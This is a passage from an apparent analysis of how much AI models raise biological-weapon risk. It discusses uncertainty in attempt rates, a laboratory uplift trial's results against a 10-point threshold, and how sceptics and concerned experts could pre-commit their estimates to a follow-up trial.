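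The reviewers were less certain about harm than about capability. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would want to do this and on whether the pathogen would be viable. Historical cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and a comparison with plots against US presidents suggests about 0.1. Some respondents to an earlier survey gave figures as high as 100 for science graduates, but Righetti suspects they misread the question. A laboratory trial can't narrow the range of estimates for the attempt rate, though governments with private intelligence might.

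The risk model would have made parts of the earlier dispute easier to follow, because a high VCT score affects its estimates only once someone specifies how much the score should raise the share of people who could do the laboratory work. Active Site's trial provides direct evidence about that share. The upper end of its 95% interval for AI's effect was a 6.9-point improvement, so on a strict reading the mid-2025 AI models did not reach the 10-point threshold. However, the trial matches the condition imperfectly, since most participants were undergraduates and their tasks only resembled the specified ones.

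Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about later stages applies mainly to the last row. A sceptic who thinks an attempt has a 2% chance of starting an epidemic, not 20%, would cut the estimated risk with AI from 1.0% to 0.1%. But the estimated risk without AI would fall by the same factor, so AI would still multiply the risk by about seven.

Before Active Site publishes its follow-up trial, people on both sides could fill in the table for several possible results. They could still change their figures later. But a sceptic who responded to a positive laboratory result by lowering their estimate of how many people are willing to try would have to explain what a trial of laboratory skill had shown about willingness. So would a concerned expert who raised that estimate after a null result.
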